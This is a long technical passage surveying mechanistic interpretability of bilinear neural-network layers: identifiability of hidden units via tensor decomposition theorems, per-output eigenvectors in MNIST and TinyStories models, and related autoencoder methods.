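None of the conditions above covers a TinyStories layer, which has 512 inputs, 512 outputs and 2,048 hidden units. Even for the unsymmetrised tensor, the k-ranks add up to at most 1,536, but Kruskal's theorem requires at least 4,098.

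Counting equations and unknowns is more encouraging. The symmetrised tensor has 67,239,936 independent entries, each of which gives one equation. The hidden units have 2,048 × 1,534 unknowns, or about 3.1 million. That is over 21 equations per unknown, more than enough to allow a unique solution. Layer A has only six equations for eight unknowns, so its function could not fully determine its units.

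Counting equations doesn't prove that the units are unique, because some equations can be redundant. Mathematicians call the units generically identifiable if they are unique for all weights except a set of measure zero. Weights drawn from a continuous probability distribution would then give unique units with probability one.

For ordinary three-way tensors, these results go far beyond Kruskal's bound. Chiantini and Ottaviani (2011), in *On generic identifiability of 3-tensors of small rank*, proved uniqueness up to a number of terms that grows with the product of the two smaller dimensions. For a 512 × 512 × 512 tensor, their bound exceeds 16,000 terms. According to Borsoi and colleagues, later work extends uniqueness to nearly every rank below the generic rank, which is about 87,500 for a tensor of this size.

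But these theorems concern tensors with no symmetry, so they don't settle the question for the layer's function. Generic results for blocks, such as those in *On partial and generic uniqueness of block term tensor decompositions* (2013), have the same limitation. Domanov and De Lathauwer (2018) prove that blocks of rank two are generically unique for up to 512 terms when each side has length 512. But symmetric blocks have measure zero among all blocks of rank two, so a theorem about almost all blocks might not apply to any bilinear layer.

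*Nondefectivity of invariant secant varieties* (Taveira Blomenhofer and Casarotti, 2023) proves a theorem that covers the symmetrised case, although it doesn't discuss that case separately. The theorem applies to sums of terms of a given kind when two conditions hold. Invertible changes of coordinates must turn each term into another of the same kind, and the space containing the sums must have no smaller nonzero subspace that all these changes preserve. The symmetrised hidden units d ⊗ sym(l rᵀ) satisfy both conditions, with separate changes of coordinates for the inputs and the outputs.

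A small change to one hidden unit's weights moves the tensor within a space of 1,534 dimensions. If the spaces for different units don't overlap, small changes to the other units can't undo it. The proof adds units one at a time and tracks the overlap between the combined space of the existing units and the space of a typical new one. If this overlap is nonzero and stays the same size after another unit is added, exchanging the existing units one by one for other typical units leaves it unchanged. The overlap then lies in the combined space for almost every choice of units, so changes of coordinates must preserve it. The only nonzero subspace that they all preserve is the whole space.

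So once an overlap appears, it grows by at least one dimension with every added unit until the combined space fills all 67,239,936 dimensions, which takes at most 1,534 further units. Filling the space takes at least 43,834 units in total, so there is no overlap up to 42,299 units.

This argument rules out a continuous family of alternative layers, but not isolated ones. Casarotti and Mella (2019), in *From non Defectivity to Identifiability*, developed a way to exclude isolated alternatives for many kinds of decomposition. Taveira Blomenhofer and Casarotti use a later theorem by Massarenti and Mella, which requires that a unit's 1,534-dimensional space determine the unit up to scale and finitely many possibilities. A bilinear layer with at least two outputs meets this requirement. If we read the space along an output direction perpendicular to d_h, only multiples of the product (l_h·x)(r_h·x)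 remain. This reveals both d_h and the product, and the product determines its factors.

A generic untied layer of this size has identifiable hidden units if it has at most 42,298 of them, about 20 times as many as the TinyStories layers have. The proof uses complex numbers, but the result also holds for real weights. The exceptional complex weights all satisfy a polynomial equation that doesn't hold for all complex weights. That equation can't hold for all real weights either, so the real exceptions have measure zero.

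For tied layers, Taveira Blomenhofer and Casarotti state the corresponding theorem themselves, and with 512 inputs and 512 outputs it covers up to 64,704 units. An earlier bound, from Laface, Massarenti and Rischter's *On secant defectiveness and identifiability of Segre-Veronese varieties* (2020), covers only 128. The table lists the limits for layers of this shape. The Kruskal and block-term rows assume the largest possible k-ranks.

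| Layer and method | Largest number of hidden units covered |
|---|---|
| Tied, Kruskal's theorem | 767 |
| Tied, generic bound in Domanov and De Lathauwer's 2014 paper | 991 |
| Tied, Taveira Blomenhofer and Casarotti | 64,704 |
| Untied, all l_h and r_h independent | 256 |
| Untied, block version of the k-rank | 510 |
| Untied, Taveira Blomenhofer and Casarotti | 42,298 |

Generic identifiability also implies that, for almost all weights, no layer with fewer than 2,048 hidden units computes exactly the same function as a TinyStories-sized layer. If a smaller layer did, we could add a spare unit and use it to split an existing unit in many ways, so the original units wouldn't be unique. A smaller layer could still approximate the function well.

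In such a layer, the rows of L and R and the columns of D in the trained weights already give the only joint decomposition into as many products as there are hidden units, so no search is needed. Every layer of the same width that computes the same function would have the same hidden units, which would be a much stronger reason to study them individually than the weights alone provide.

### How trained weights can be exceptional

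The theorems cover almost all weights, but trained weights may be among the exceptions, because training on a task can favour arrangements that have measure zero among random weights.

One such arrangement is a shared factor. A layer might use the same direction to control several others, which would give it hidden units such as x₁x₂ and x₁x₃. These aren't identifiable, because

d₁x₁x₂ + d₂x₁x₃ = (d₁ − d₂)x₁x₂ + d₂x₁(x₂ + x₃).

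The function determines the shared factor x₁, but not what each unit multiplies it by. It also doesn't determine the units when their output vectors are parallel. If two units compute x₁x₂ and x₃x₄, and each output receives a multiple of their sum, then units computing x₁(x₂ + cx₃) and x₃(x₄ − cx₁) give the same outputs for any number c. The units are also not determined when one of them is unused (d_h = 0), because another unit can be split across the two.

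More generally, two hidden units whose output vectors aren't parallel can be exchanged for two others when some combination of their products is itself a new product. An example is

x₁x₂ + x₃(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) = (x₁ + x₃)(x₂ + x₃).

No exchange is possible for a pair of hidden units whose four input vectors are linearly independent, because every combination that includes both units' products then has a matrix of rank four. A researcher could check all of the roughly 2.1 million pairs in a layer with 2,048 units. Even if every pair passed, this wouldn't prove that the layer's function determines its hidden units, because three or more units might still be exchangeable as a group.

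A stronger test uses the rank of the matrix of derivatives of the symmetrised tensor with respect to all the weights. If the rank is 1,534 times the number of units, no continuous family of alternative layers passes through the trained one. For a TinyStories layer, this matrix would have about 67 million rows and 3.1 million columns. Domanov and De Lathauwer (2014) describe a similar calculation for ordinary CP decompositions. Earlier researchers had carried it out for tensors with up to 15,000 entries, but it soon becomes infeasible for larger ones.

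Trained weights always contain some noise, so exact exceptions are unlikely, but near exceptions can matter just as much in practice. Suppose the two units are x₁x₂ and (x₁ + 0.01x₄)x₃, which nearly share a factor. Replacing them with x₁x₂ and x₁(x₂ + x₃), as above, changes the outputs by only 0.01x₃x₄ times d₂. The function still determines the original units in principle, but the alternatives produce nearly the same outputs. The theorems on generic identifiability give no bound on how small such differences can be.

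### Squaring a complex number

A layer with two inputs and two outputs is enough to show a complete failure. Let

y₁ = x₁² − x₂² and y₂ = 2x₁x₂.

The layer squares the complex number z = x₁ + ix₂, since z² = y₁ + iy₂. The interaction matrix for y₁ has rows (1, 0) and (0, −1), and the one for y₂ has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0).

The layer's output along the direction at angle φ is cos φ · y₁ + sin φ · y₂. The matrix for this output has rows (cos φ, sin φ) and (sin φ, −cos φ), and its eigenvalues are 1 and −1 for every φ. Because one eigenvalue is positive and the other is negative, the output is a product of two linear functions, so every output direction gives a possible hidden unit. The products for any two non-parallel directions form a valid two-unit layer, because y₁ and y₂ are both linear combinations of them.

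| Output direction | Output | As a single hidden unit | Eigenvectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | x₁² − x₂² | (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) | (1, 0), (0, 1) |
| (3, 4) | 3x₁² + 8x₁x₂ − 3x₂² | (3x₁ − x₂)(x₁ + 3x₂) | (2, 1), (1, −2) |
| (0, 1) | 2x₁x₂ | 2x₁ · x₂ | (1, 1), (1, −1) |
| (−4, 3) | −4x₁² + 6x₁x₂ + 4x₂² | −2(2x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − 2x₂) | (1, 3), (3, −1) |

Any two rows of the table give the hidden units of a valid layer. Layers A and B are examples, because both compute 3y₁ + 4y₂ as output 1 and y₁ as output 2. Layer B uses the first two rows, and layer A uses the first and third, apart from a factor of 2.

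The per-output eigenvectors don't identify the hidden units. For each output direction they are unique up to sign, because 1 and −1 are different eigenvalues. But an output direction at angle φ has eigenvectors at φ/2 and φ/2 + 90°, so they pass through every direction in the plane as the output direction turns. The hidden unit's factors turn with them, always at 45° to the eigenvectors. In the table, the eigenvectors for (3, 4) point along the factors for (−4, 3), and vice versa.

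This freedom comes from a symmetry of the function. If we rotate the input by an angle α, the output rotates by 2α, since squaring a complex number doubles its angle. We can therefore rotate all the hidden vectors by α and compensate by rotating the output vectors by 2α, and the layer still computes z². Similarly, in any layer, if a continuous family of input changes has the same effect as a family of output changes, we can use these changes to transform the hidden units' vectors without changing the function. The units can then be identifiable only if the transformations just rescale their vectors.

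Some facts about the computation don't depend on the choice of units. Suppose a larger layer contains this pair along with other units that read different inputs and write to different outputs. The function then determines the plane of x₁ and x₂, the plane of outputs that the pair affects, and the map from the first to the second, which squares a complex number. A researcher could report this two-dimensional component as a whole, but it would be a mistake to assign separate meanings to its two units. Knowing only the plane of x₁ and x₂ wouldn't be enough to tell whether the layer squares a complex number there or computes some other pair of quadratic functions.

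### Frequency pairs in modular addition

A closely related symmetry appears in networks that learn modular addition, the task of adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a single bilinear layer on this task. Its accuracy on unseen examples jumped from chance to perfect partway through training. The layer then kept reorganising into particular Fourier frequencies, which settled only near the end.

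In the Fourier algorithm, each frequency ω represents a number a by the pair (cos ωa, sin ωa), which is a point on a circle. The layer can combine the pairs for a and b with the formulas

cos ω(a + b) = cos ωa cos ωb − sin ωa sin ωb,
sin ω(a + b) = sin ωa cos ωb + cos ωa sin ωb.

These are the real and imaginary parts of a product of two complex numbers. When the two numbers are equal, the product reduces to the squaring example. The score for a possible answer c contains cos ω(a + b − c), which is the output along the direction (cos ωc, sin ωc). This term is largest when c is the correct remainder. The scores for the p answers therefore use projections of the same two-dimensional output onto p directions.

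Complex multiplication has two free angles instead of one. We can rotate the pair for a by α and the pair for b by β, then rotate the outputs back by α + β. Applying these rotations to the hidden units changes the units but not the layer's function. If the layer implements the algorithm exactly, we can choose both angles separately for each frequency, so the function doesn't determine the hidden units' phases (their angles on the circle).

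The eigenvectors are also less well determined than in the squaring example. For one frequency and one answer c, with the cosine and sine inputs as coordinates, the interaction matrix has the eigenvalues ½ and −½, each twice. The function therefore determines two planes for that answer, but no particular eigenvectors within them, and the planes rotate as c changes. In a trained layer, small departures from the exact algorithm would make the equal eigenvalues differ, which would single out specific eigenvectors and phases. These would reflect the departures rather than the addition, so the frequencies are safer to interpret than the individual units or eigenvectors.

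## What have per-output eigenvectors shown in trained models?

Per-output eigenvectors have given their clearest results in small image classifiers. A few eigenvectors per class preserve almost all of the accuracy, and many look like recognisable strokes. The evidence from language models is more limited and consists mainly of one hand-picked circuit and a set of correlations that depend strongly on the choice of output directions.

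### Strokes and edges in image classifiers

Pearce and colleagues trained small networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing images). Each network had a linear embedding, one bilinear layer and a linear map to ten class scores. They computed the eigenvectors of the interaction matrix for each class score and displayed them as images.

The top positive eigenvector for a digit either picks out a curve specific to that digit or resembles the whole digit. For the digit 5, the first two positive eigenvectors respond to the top horizontal stroke in two different positions, and the next two respond to the bottom part. The negative eigenvectors are less intuitive, but they tend to respond to strokes that would turn the digit into another one. The first negative eigenvector for 4, for example, covers a stroke that would probably make the image a 9. In Fashion-MNIST, the top eigenvectors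 detect edges in particular places, such as the gap between trouser legs.

These descriptions rely on people's judgment of the images, but truncation gives a more objective test. In their workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues found that a classifier with up to 300 eigenvectors per digit lost less than 1% accuracy when they kept only the 10 with the largest eigenvalues. In the later paper, they report a drop of 0.01% with a handful of eigenvectors per digit. So each digit's score depends mostly on a small part of the input space. But the test can't show that the eigenvectors are the right directions within that part, because other sets of squares or products can reproduce the same truncated matrix.

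The top positive eigenvector can also be misleading by itself. In the workshop paper's classifier, the three images that most strongly activated the first positive eigenvector for the digit 1 were all 4s. The first negative eigenvector for 1 responds to horizontal lines in the middle of the image, so Pearce and colleagues expect it to cancel this mistake. In the later paper, a badly drawn 5 activated the positive eigenvectors for 5, 6 and 8 about equally. The network classified it correctly because the negative eigenvectors lowered the score for 5 the least.

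Pearce and colleagues also decomposed a classifier with two bilinear layers, working backwards from the class scores. Each digit typically had one large positive and one large negative eigenvalue in the second layer. For the digit 6, the first-layer eigenvectors that drive the positive term contain sharp lines specific to a 6, while some of those that drive the negative term show only a vague 6. They hypothesise that the negative term penalises images that merely resemble a 6.

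How interpretable the eigenvectors look depends on how the network was trained. Without regularisation, they have large weights on pixels near the edge of the image, which are rarely lit. Adding random noise during training removed these weights, and in the workshop paper it raised validation accuracy from 98.05% to 98.34%. Noise combined with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, gave the same accuracy as no regularisation but much cleaner eigenvectors. One likely reason the eigenvectors can change without affecting accuracy is that rarely lit pixels hardly affect accuracy, whereas the eigendecomposition treats all input directions alike.

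The effect of noise on the number of important eigenvectors is less clear. In the main text of the later paper, Pearce and colleagues write that more noise lowers the rank of the interaction matrices. In an appendix, they measure the opposite and find that weight decay lowers the rank instead.

They also used the eigenvectors to build adversarial masks, patterns added to an image to make the network misclassify it. Because eigenvectors of different digits overlap, they built each mask from the pseudo-inverse of a set of eigenvectors. The masks reduced accuracy much more than the same masks with their pixels shuffled. For a network trained without regularisation, they could build a mask using only edge pixels that are active in fewer than 1% of images. They found this weakness by looking at the weights, without running the network on any images.

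### Recovering a hidden rule

Researchers rarely know what rule a trained network has learned, so it is hard to check whether eigenvectors describe it correctly. Pearce and colleagues found a test case in an interpretability challenge set by Stephen Casper in 2023. The task is to work out how a network labels MNIST images as True or False. The hidden rule is that an image is True if it is similar to a particular picture of a 1, or to that picture with light and dark reversed.

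A single square can express most of this rule. Let t be the target picture, with pixel values between 0 and 1, so its negative is 1 − t. If the entries of v sum to zero, then v·(1 − t) = −v·t, and (v·x)² has the same value for the picture and its negative. The network then only needs a threshold to decide which values count as True, so Pearce and colleagues gave it biases, which they left out of their other models.

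They trained bilinear networks on the task and decomposed the True score minus the False score. Each time, one eigenvalue was large and positive, and the others were close to zero. The leading eigenvector computed the similarity to the target that the rule requires. Two weaker eigenvectors seemed to fit peculiarities of the training images and disappeared with stronger regularisation.

The result is good evidence that the method can find a rule without access to the data, but the task was well suited to it. The rule is nearly a single square, and a rank-one matrix determines its direction even without requiring perpendicular vectors. A rule with two overlapping target pictures would be a harder test, since the eigenvectors could be mixtures of the two. The challenge's original network also wasn't bilinear, so Pearce and colleagues had to train a new network on the same task. Stefan Heimersheim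 and Marius Hobbhahn had already solved the original challenge by combining other methods, using the dataset and a hint.

### What agreement between training runs means

Finding the same eigenvectors in networks that started from different random weights might suggest that the eigenvectors are real parts of the computation. In the workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues matched the positive eigenvectors of one classifier to the most similar ones in other classifiers of the same size. With a layer size of 300, the cosine similarity was about 0.9 for roughly the top five eigenvectors per digit. With a layer size of 30, it was between 0.5 and 0.6 for the top eigenvectors.

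Choosing the best match makes the similarity higher than it would be for a fixed pairing. In the later paper, Pearce and colleagues therefore compared eigenvectors of the same rank. Over five runs, the top eigenvectors had a similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 (angles of about 37 to 26 degrees), which was generally higher in larger models. Eigenvectors of different digits overlap too, so their similarity would be a better baseline than zero.

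But the eigenvectors are calculated from the layer's function. Two runs that learn the same function in the same input coordinates have the same eigenvectors wherever the eigenvalues are distinct, even if their hidden units differ in the way those of layers A and B do. So high similarity between eigenvectors may show only that the runs learned similar functions.

We can see how closely the two are related by comparing the interaction matrices directly. Suppose one run has the matrix Q with eigenvalues λ_i and eigenvectors v_i, and another has Q̂ with eigenvalues μ_j and eigenvectors w_j. Multiplying the corresponding entries of the two matrices and adding up the results gives

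Σ_i Σ_j λ_i μ_j (v_i·w_j)².

If one eigenvalue dominates each matrix, the cosine similarity between the matrices is approximately the square of the similarity between their top eigenvectors. An eigenvector similarity of 0.85 then corresponds to a matrix similarity of about 0.72. So comparing the eigenvectors is close to comparing the functions.

Knowing that separate runs learn similar functions is still useful, since networks with the same accuracy can behave differently on unusual inputs. But we can't use this agreement to judge whether eigenvectors are better components than others calculated from the same matrix. For instance, we could combine the top positive and top negative eigenvectors into a product of two linear factors. If the eigenvectors and eigenvalues agree between runs, those factors will too.

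Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues provide a more direct measure, a version of their similarity score for a single output. They trained a classifier on house-number photographs, adding one digit at a time, and used the measure to find which class scores had changed. It could also measure, without eigenvectors, how similar two runs' functions are. It would not measure whether the runs' individual components agree. In bilinear autoencoders, for example, Dooms and colleagues found a stable input subspace even though the individual components disagreed.

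### Layers that are not exactly bilinear

Tarasov and colleagues point out that these methods are hard to use more widely because deployed language models still use gated layers with an activation function. Researchers therefore have to train bilinear versions from scratch. Fine-tuning an existing model, as in the TinyLlama experiment described earlier, may take less compute, but Pearce and colleagues report only its effect on the loss. Two papers from 2025 instead apply eigendecomposition to layers with an activation function.

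Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, approximated an ordinary ReLU network with a quadratic function. They derived formulas for the quadratic function with the smallest mean squared error on normally distributed inputs. For MNIST, they started with a fit to standard normal inputs, then refined it on random inputs with the same class averages and correlations as the real images. The quadratic function has an interaction matrix for each class, which they decomposed into eigenvectors.

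Belrose and Rigg repeated this for networks saved at different points in training. The top eigenvector for the digit 3 started as noise and was most recognisable between about 4,000 and 16,000 training steps. After that, the network began to overfit and the eigenvector developed visual artefacts. Even at the end of training, the quadratic functions explained more than 95% of the variance in the network's outputs, but only for the input distribution used in the fit. A different distribution could give a different quadratic function with different eigenvectors. A bilinear layer avoids this problem because its output is quadratic for every input.

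The other approach changes the activation function. Abohwo and Mosen (2025), in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, wanted to match the performance of standard gated layers while keeping interpretable eigenvectors. Their function, in the setting they used, sends a positive number z to

(z − 0.01)/(1 + 0.5z),

and a negative number to the same value with its sign reversed. The result is about 0.66 for z = 1 and 1.67 for z = 10, and it never exceeds 2.

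Abohwo and Mosen compared the eigenvectors of their new layer with those of a bilinear layer on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, over five runs. The most important eigenvectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95, and the others at least 0.5. On MNIST, the new layer's final loss was 0.083, compared with 0.143 for the bilinear layer, but the accuracies were almost identical, at 97.85% and 97.80%. In a small TinyStories transformer, the losses were 1.902 for the new layer and 1.907 for the bilinear layer. The paper's table gives lower final losses on MNIST for GELU (0.068) and SwiGLU (0.073), although the text says at one point that the new layer had the lowest.

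The similarity of 0.95 is higher than Pearce and colleagues found between bilinear networks of the same design. The experiments used different training settings, so we can't compare the numbers directly. Still, strong input noise and the shared data may determine much of what the top eigenvectors look like.

Similar eigenvectors also mean less here than in a bilinear layer, because xᵀQx is no longer the layer's output. Abohwo and Mosen didn't test how much accuracy remains if we keep only the top eigenvectors. Their results show that the two kinds of layer have similar weights, but it is unclear how well those eigenvectors explain the new layer's predictions.

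### Arithmetic and selective forgetting

Nema and colleagues studied tasks whose correct solution has a known mathematical structure. They didn't compute per-output eigenvectors in these experiments, but they used closely related spectra. In one experiment, networks learned to add or multiply two numbers a and b modulo 97. For each possible answer, the researchers made a 97 × 97 table of the network's score for that answer on every pair of inputs.

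Their bilinear network multiplies a linear function of a's embedding by a linear function of b's embedding. If we join the two embeddings into one input vector, this is a bilinear MLP in which L acts only on a's embedding and R acts only on b's. The eigenvalues of its interaction matrices come in pairs of equal size and opposite sign, and each pair corresponds to one singular value of the matrix that connects the two embeddings.

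For addition, Nema and colleagues used entropy to measure how evenly each table's power is spread over Fourier frequencies. Entropy is log 97, or about 4.57, when all 97 frequencies are equally strong. The bilinear network scored about 3.5, and networks with ReLU or sigmoid activations scored below 2. Nema and colleagues conclude that the bilinear network came close to the true structure, while the other two memorised a few isolated frequencies.

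The embedding size may explain the bilinear network's score. The embeddings have 32 dimensions, so no table can have a rank above 32. If each frequency in the table occupies a single entry of its Fourier transform, the table can contain at most 32 frequencies, and its entropy can't exceed log 32, or about 3.47. The score of 3.5 is close to this limit. A low score isn't necessarily evidence of memorisation, because the Fourier algorithm can work with only a few frequencies. The bilinear layer trained by Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also ended up using particular frequencies.

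The same limit affects the multiplication results, where the bilinear network's tables could have at most 32 dimensions. Nema and colleagues found that about 25 dimensions captured 90% of the power in these tables, and saw this as evidence that the network had found a low-rank solution. But we would need results from larger embeddings to know whether training favours low rank.

A further experiment tested whether removing hidden units could eliminate one of a network's computations while preserving another. The input had three parts, and the target was the sum of two interactions, one between the first and second parts and one between the second and third. Hidden units in the bilinear network specialised in one interaction or the other, and many were unused. Removing the units that contributed most to the first interaction eliminated nearly all of it, while the network kept more than 90%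 of its performance on the second. In a ReLU network, most units responded to all three parts, so removing the first interaction also damaged the second.

This experiment is about hidden units, which its single output can't determine because all their output vectors are parallel. A different choice of units could mix the two interactions and still compute the same function. The specialisation must therefore come from how the weights were trained, and Nema and colleagues' penalty on the size of individual weights may have encouraged it. They also caution that the results may not carry over to perception or other less structured tasks, because the tasks they studied have a clear algebraic structure.

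### A negation circuit in a language model

For language models, Pearce and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to choose the output directions. In the fourth layer of their 6-layer TinyStories model, a feature they call the not-good feature is active on words such as "not", "never" and "wasn't", and raises the scores of positive words such as "good", "safe" and "nice". A second feature does the same for negative words, and the two point in almost opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.975.

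The strongest interactions in the not-good feature's matrix are between input features for negation and input features that predict negative words. Neither group interacts much with itself, so both must be present to activate the feature strongly, as in a logical AND. When the model is about to predict a negative word but the current word is a negation, it raises the scores of positive words instead.

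The interaction matrix has two eigenvalues that stand out from the rest, 0.62 and −0.66, with eigenvectors v and w. In a simplified version of the circuit, the negative-sentiment feature adds 1 to both v·x and w·x, while the negation feature adds 1 to v·x and subtracts 1 from w·x.

| Active input features | v·x | w·x | 0.62(v·x)² − 0.66(w·x)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative sentiment only | 1 | 1 | −0.04 |
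| Negation only | 1 | −1 | −0.04 |
| Both | 2 | 0 | 2.48 |

As with x₁x₂, the two terms nearly cancel when only one input feature is active, and neither eigenvector represents negation alone or sentiment alone.

The formula for turning two eigenvectors into a product gives a simpler description, combining the two terms into a single hidden unit (l·x)(r·x). Here l = 0.79v + 0.81w and r = 0.79v − 0.81w, which are about 92 degrees apart. In the simplified circuit, l·x responds almost entirely to negative sentiment and r·x almost entirely to negation. The eigenvectors span the same plane as l and r, but l and r are easier to interpret for this circuit.

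In the real model, the two eigenvectors only partly predict the not-good feature. Their combined output has a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's activation, so a straight-line fit explains about 44% of the variance. The correlation is 0.76 at large activations. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this circuit. It shows that the method can find an understandable computation in a language model, but we can't infer from it how many other features have one.

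### How the results depend on the output directions

To see whether a few eigenvectors are enough for other features, Pearce and colleagues tested autoencoder features from three bilinear transformers. One was the TinyStories model, and the other two had 162 million and 335 million parameters and were trained on FineWeb, a collection of web text. They compared each feature's activation with the output of its top eigenvectors. The average correlation was about 0.65 with one eigenvector, and most features had a correlation above 0.75 with two, so the negation circuit was not unusual in needing only a few eigenvectors.

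Pearce and colleagues calculated these correlations only over inputs where the feature was active, so they measure how well the eigenvectors predict the strength of an active feature, but not how often the eigenvectors would wrongly predict activity when the feature is off. They report that correlations are generally lower for inactive features and attribute this to noise. Whether a feature is active also depends on competing features, because these autoencoders keep only the 30 strongest features for each input.

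The output directions mattered a great deal. Pearce and colleagues trained five autoencoders on the same layer of the largest model, each for twice as long as the one before, and measured how well two eigenvectors predicted each autoencoder's features.

| Relative training time | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Language model performance recovered | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
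| Mean correlation with two eigenvectors | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

The mean correlation more than tripled, while the usual measures of autoencoder quality barely changed. All five cases used the same bilinear layer and differed only in the output directions. So we can't call a layer's computations simple and low-rank without specifying the outputs. A researcher who stopped after the shortest training run would have concluded that two eigenvectors explain very little, and would have seen no sign of a problem in the reconstruction error.

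One possible explanation is that directions from a briefly trained autoencoder still contain a lot of noise. Since Q(u) is linear in u, adding a noise vector e to the direction u gives Q(u) + Q(e). Q(e) mixes the interactions of many unrelated outputs, which can spread the result over many eigenvectors. If so, longer training would move the directions closer to outputs that the layer computes in a simple way, and low rank could help identify good output directions. But the experiment doesn't test this explanation. The correlation was still rising at the last doubling of training time, so it isn't clear where it would level off.

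### Mixed meanings and split features

Even with a good output direction, an eigenvector may combine unrelated patterns. In the workshop paper's "swim" example, from a one-layer TinyStories transformer, Pearce and colleagues subtracted the average direction of other verbs. Most of the eigenvectors then seemed to have one meaning, but the top positive one responded both to phrases such as "love to", which can come before a verb, and to passages about putting on clothes, where "swim" may be the start of "swimsuit". Both responses depended on a wider context of pools or water.

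The same thing happens in image models. One of the eigenvectors for the digit 1 has positive and negative parts that match 1s with different slopes. Because the response is squared, either slope raises the score.

A simple calculation shows why training might produce such combinations. If w₁ and w₂ are two patterns, then

((w₁ + w₂)·x)² = (w₁·x)² + (w₂·x)² + 2(w₁·x)(w₂·x).

If no training input activates both patterns, the last term is always zero on the training data. One square along w₁ + w₂ then gives the same outputs as two separate squares, so separating the patterns would not lower the training loss. Pearce and colleagues therefore expect sparse inputs to produce more mixed eigenvectors. Language models could be especially prone to this because most words and contexts are absent from any given input.

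The opposite problem is that a single feature can be spread over several eigenvectors. When Pearce and colleagues shifted the training images by up to 7 pixels, similar patterns appeared at different locations in several eigenvectors. The network may have needed a separate detector for each position. But detectors for neighbouring positions overlap, while the eigenvectors must be perpendicular before they are converted into images. The eigenvectors could therefore be mixtures of the detectors the network uses. The two eigenvectors that respond to the top stroke of a 5 could also be mixtures.

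Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that an eigenvector is not guaranteed to have a single meaning. In deep models, their method already depends on data because the output directions come from autoencoders trained on data. Checking what an eigenvector means also requires data. The two meanings of the top "swim" eigenvector became clear only when they looked at the text that activated it.

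## Which directions do researchers treat as the model's features?

Researchers haven't agreed on which directions in a bilinear layer to call features. Some start from meaningful outputs and use eigenvectors to explain them. Others look for components that many outputs share. The most recent papers focus more on subspaces, or on the layer's function as a whole, than on any single direction.

### Sharkey's primitive features

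Sharkey worried that a network might have too many features to list. Researchers believe that networks use superposition, representing more features than they have dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Some have suggested that the number of features could be exponential in the size of a layer. Sharkey compared the problem to understanding a computer program, which we can do by reading its code, without listing what it does for every possible input. He hoped that bilinear layers build their many features from a smaller set of primitive ones, which researchers could study instead.

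In his account, one branch of the layer, Rx, contains default output features, and the other, Lx, modifies them through entry-by-entry multiplication. We could describe an ordinary MLP the same way, with σ(z)/z as the modifier for an entry z, but calculating that modifier would require running the activation function we wanted to explain. In a bilinear layer, the modifier is a linear function of the input. If the input is a sum of features, the output is therefore a sum of contributions from pairs of features, and a researcher can study each pair separately.

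This leaves open which directions the default features lie along. Sharkey called the choice "somewhat arbitrary", because a linear map has no privileged basis. The simplest candidates are the singular vectors of R, but he pointed out that the largest directions in the layer's activations depend on the inputs as well as the weights. He thought independent component analysis, which looks for directions whose activations are statistically independent across a dataset, might work better. Independent directions tend to be active only occasionally, so a researcher would have fewer to consider at any one time. He also suggested applying the higher-order SVD to the whole tensor. He didn't test any of these methods, and left it as an empirical question whether they would produce understandable features.

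A further problem with methods that analyse the two branches separately is that their results can change when the layer's outputs don't. Swapping l₁ with r₁ in layer A doesn't change its outputs, but it changes the leading left singular vector of R from (0.53, −0.85) to (0.53, 0.85). Methods that decompose the symmetrised tensor avoid this problem because the swap leaves the tensor unchanged.

### Known outputs, unknown inputs

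Pearce and colleagues choose their method based on which of the layer's features they already know. When they have features for both the inputs and the outputs, they rewrite the tensor in terms of those features to see how strongly each pair of input features drives each output feature. When they have only output features, they use eigenvectors to find the input directions that matter most for each one. When they have neither, they use the flattened SVD.

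An eigenvector is important relative to an output the researcher has already chosen. In the negation circuit, for example, Pearce and colleagues labelled the sparse autoencoder's features with meanings such as negation and negative sentiment, and used the two eigenvectors to show how these features combine. In image classifiers, they treated the eigenvectors themselves as features, because many look like strokes or edges.

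Pearce and colleagues used the flattened SVD on their MNIST classifier to find features that several digits share. The most important output direction separated digits with a prominent vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a prominent horizontal line, mainly 5. The second also separated horizontal from vertical lines, but mostly in the top half of the image, where it split the digits by the orientation of their top stroke. Some directions depended mostly on a single digit, such as 5 or 6. The less important directions seemed to pick out meaningful parts of digits but were harder to describe.

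They concluded that these directions weren't particularly more interpretable than the ten digits, but expected the method to become more useful, and to require more computation, with more output classes. The gain in usefulness is plausible, because ten class scores are already few enough to study one by one. The TinyStories model has 4,096 possible output tokens but only 512 output coordinates, so the SVD would replace the 4,096 token directions with at most 512.

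One way to carry out Pearce and colleagues' other proposal, sparse dictionary learning on the tensor, would be to write every interaction matrix as a combination of a few squares from a large shared list:

Q_k = Σ_j C_kj w_j w_jᵀ, with most of the numbers C_kj equal to zero.

This is the formula for a tied layer with a sparse output matrix, so it would be a joint decomposition. Sparsity could also help choose between equivalent sets of hidden units, but the choice would depend on the output coordinates. In the complex-squaring example, if each unit may feed only one output, the units must be y₁ and y₂. If we rotated the output coordinates first, the same rule would select a different pair.

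### Autoencoders with quadratic latents

In *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, Dooms and Gauderis (2025) use bilinear layers to study the activations of existing models. An autoencoder learns to reconstruct its input from intermediate values called latents. In a standard sparse autoencoder, each latent responds to one direction. In a bilinear autoencoder, each latent is a hidden unit (l_j·x)(r_j·x), and the autoencoder reconstructs the matrix xxᵀ, which contains every product of two entries of x, rather than x itself. The decoder multiplies each latent's value by l_j r_jᵀ and adds the results.

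Dooms and Gauderis trained these autoencoders on activations from layer 18 of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. Each activation has 1,024 entries, and the autoencoder had 16,384 latents. To make each latent strongly active on only a few inputs, they penalized its density, a score that is 0 for a latent active on a single input and 1 for a latent equally active on all inputs. They could lower the average density from 0.6 to 0.2 without worsening the reconstruction.

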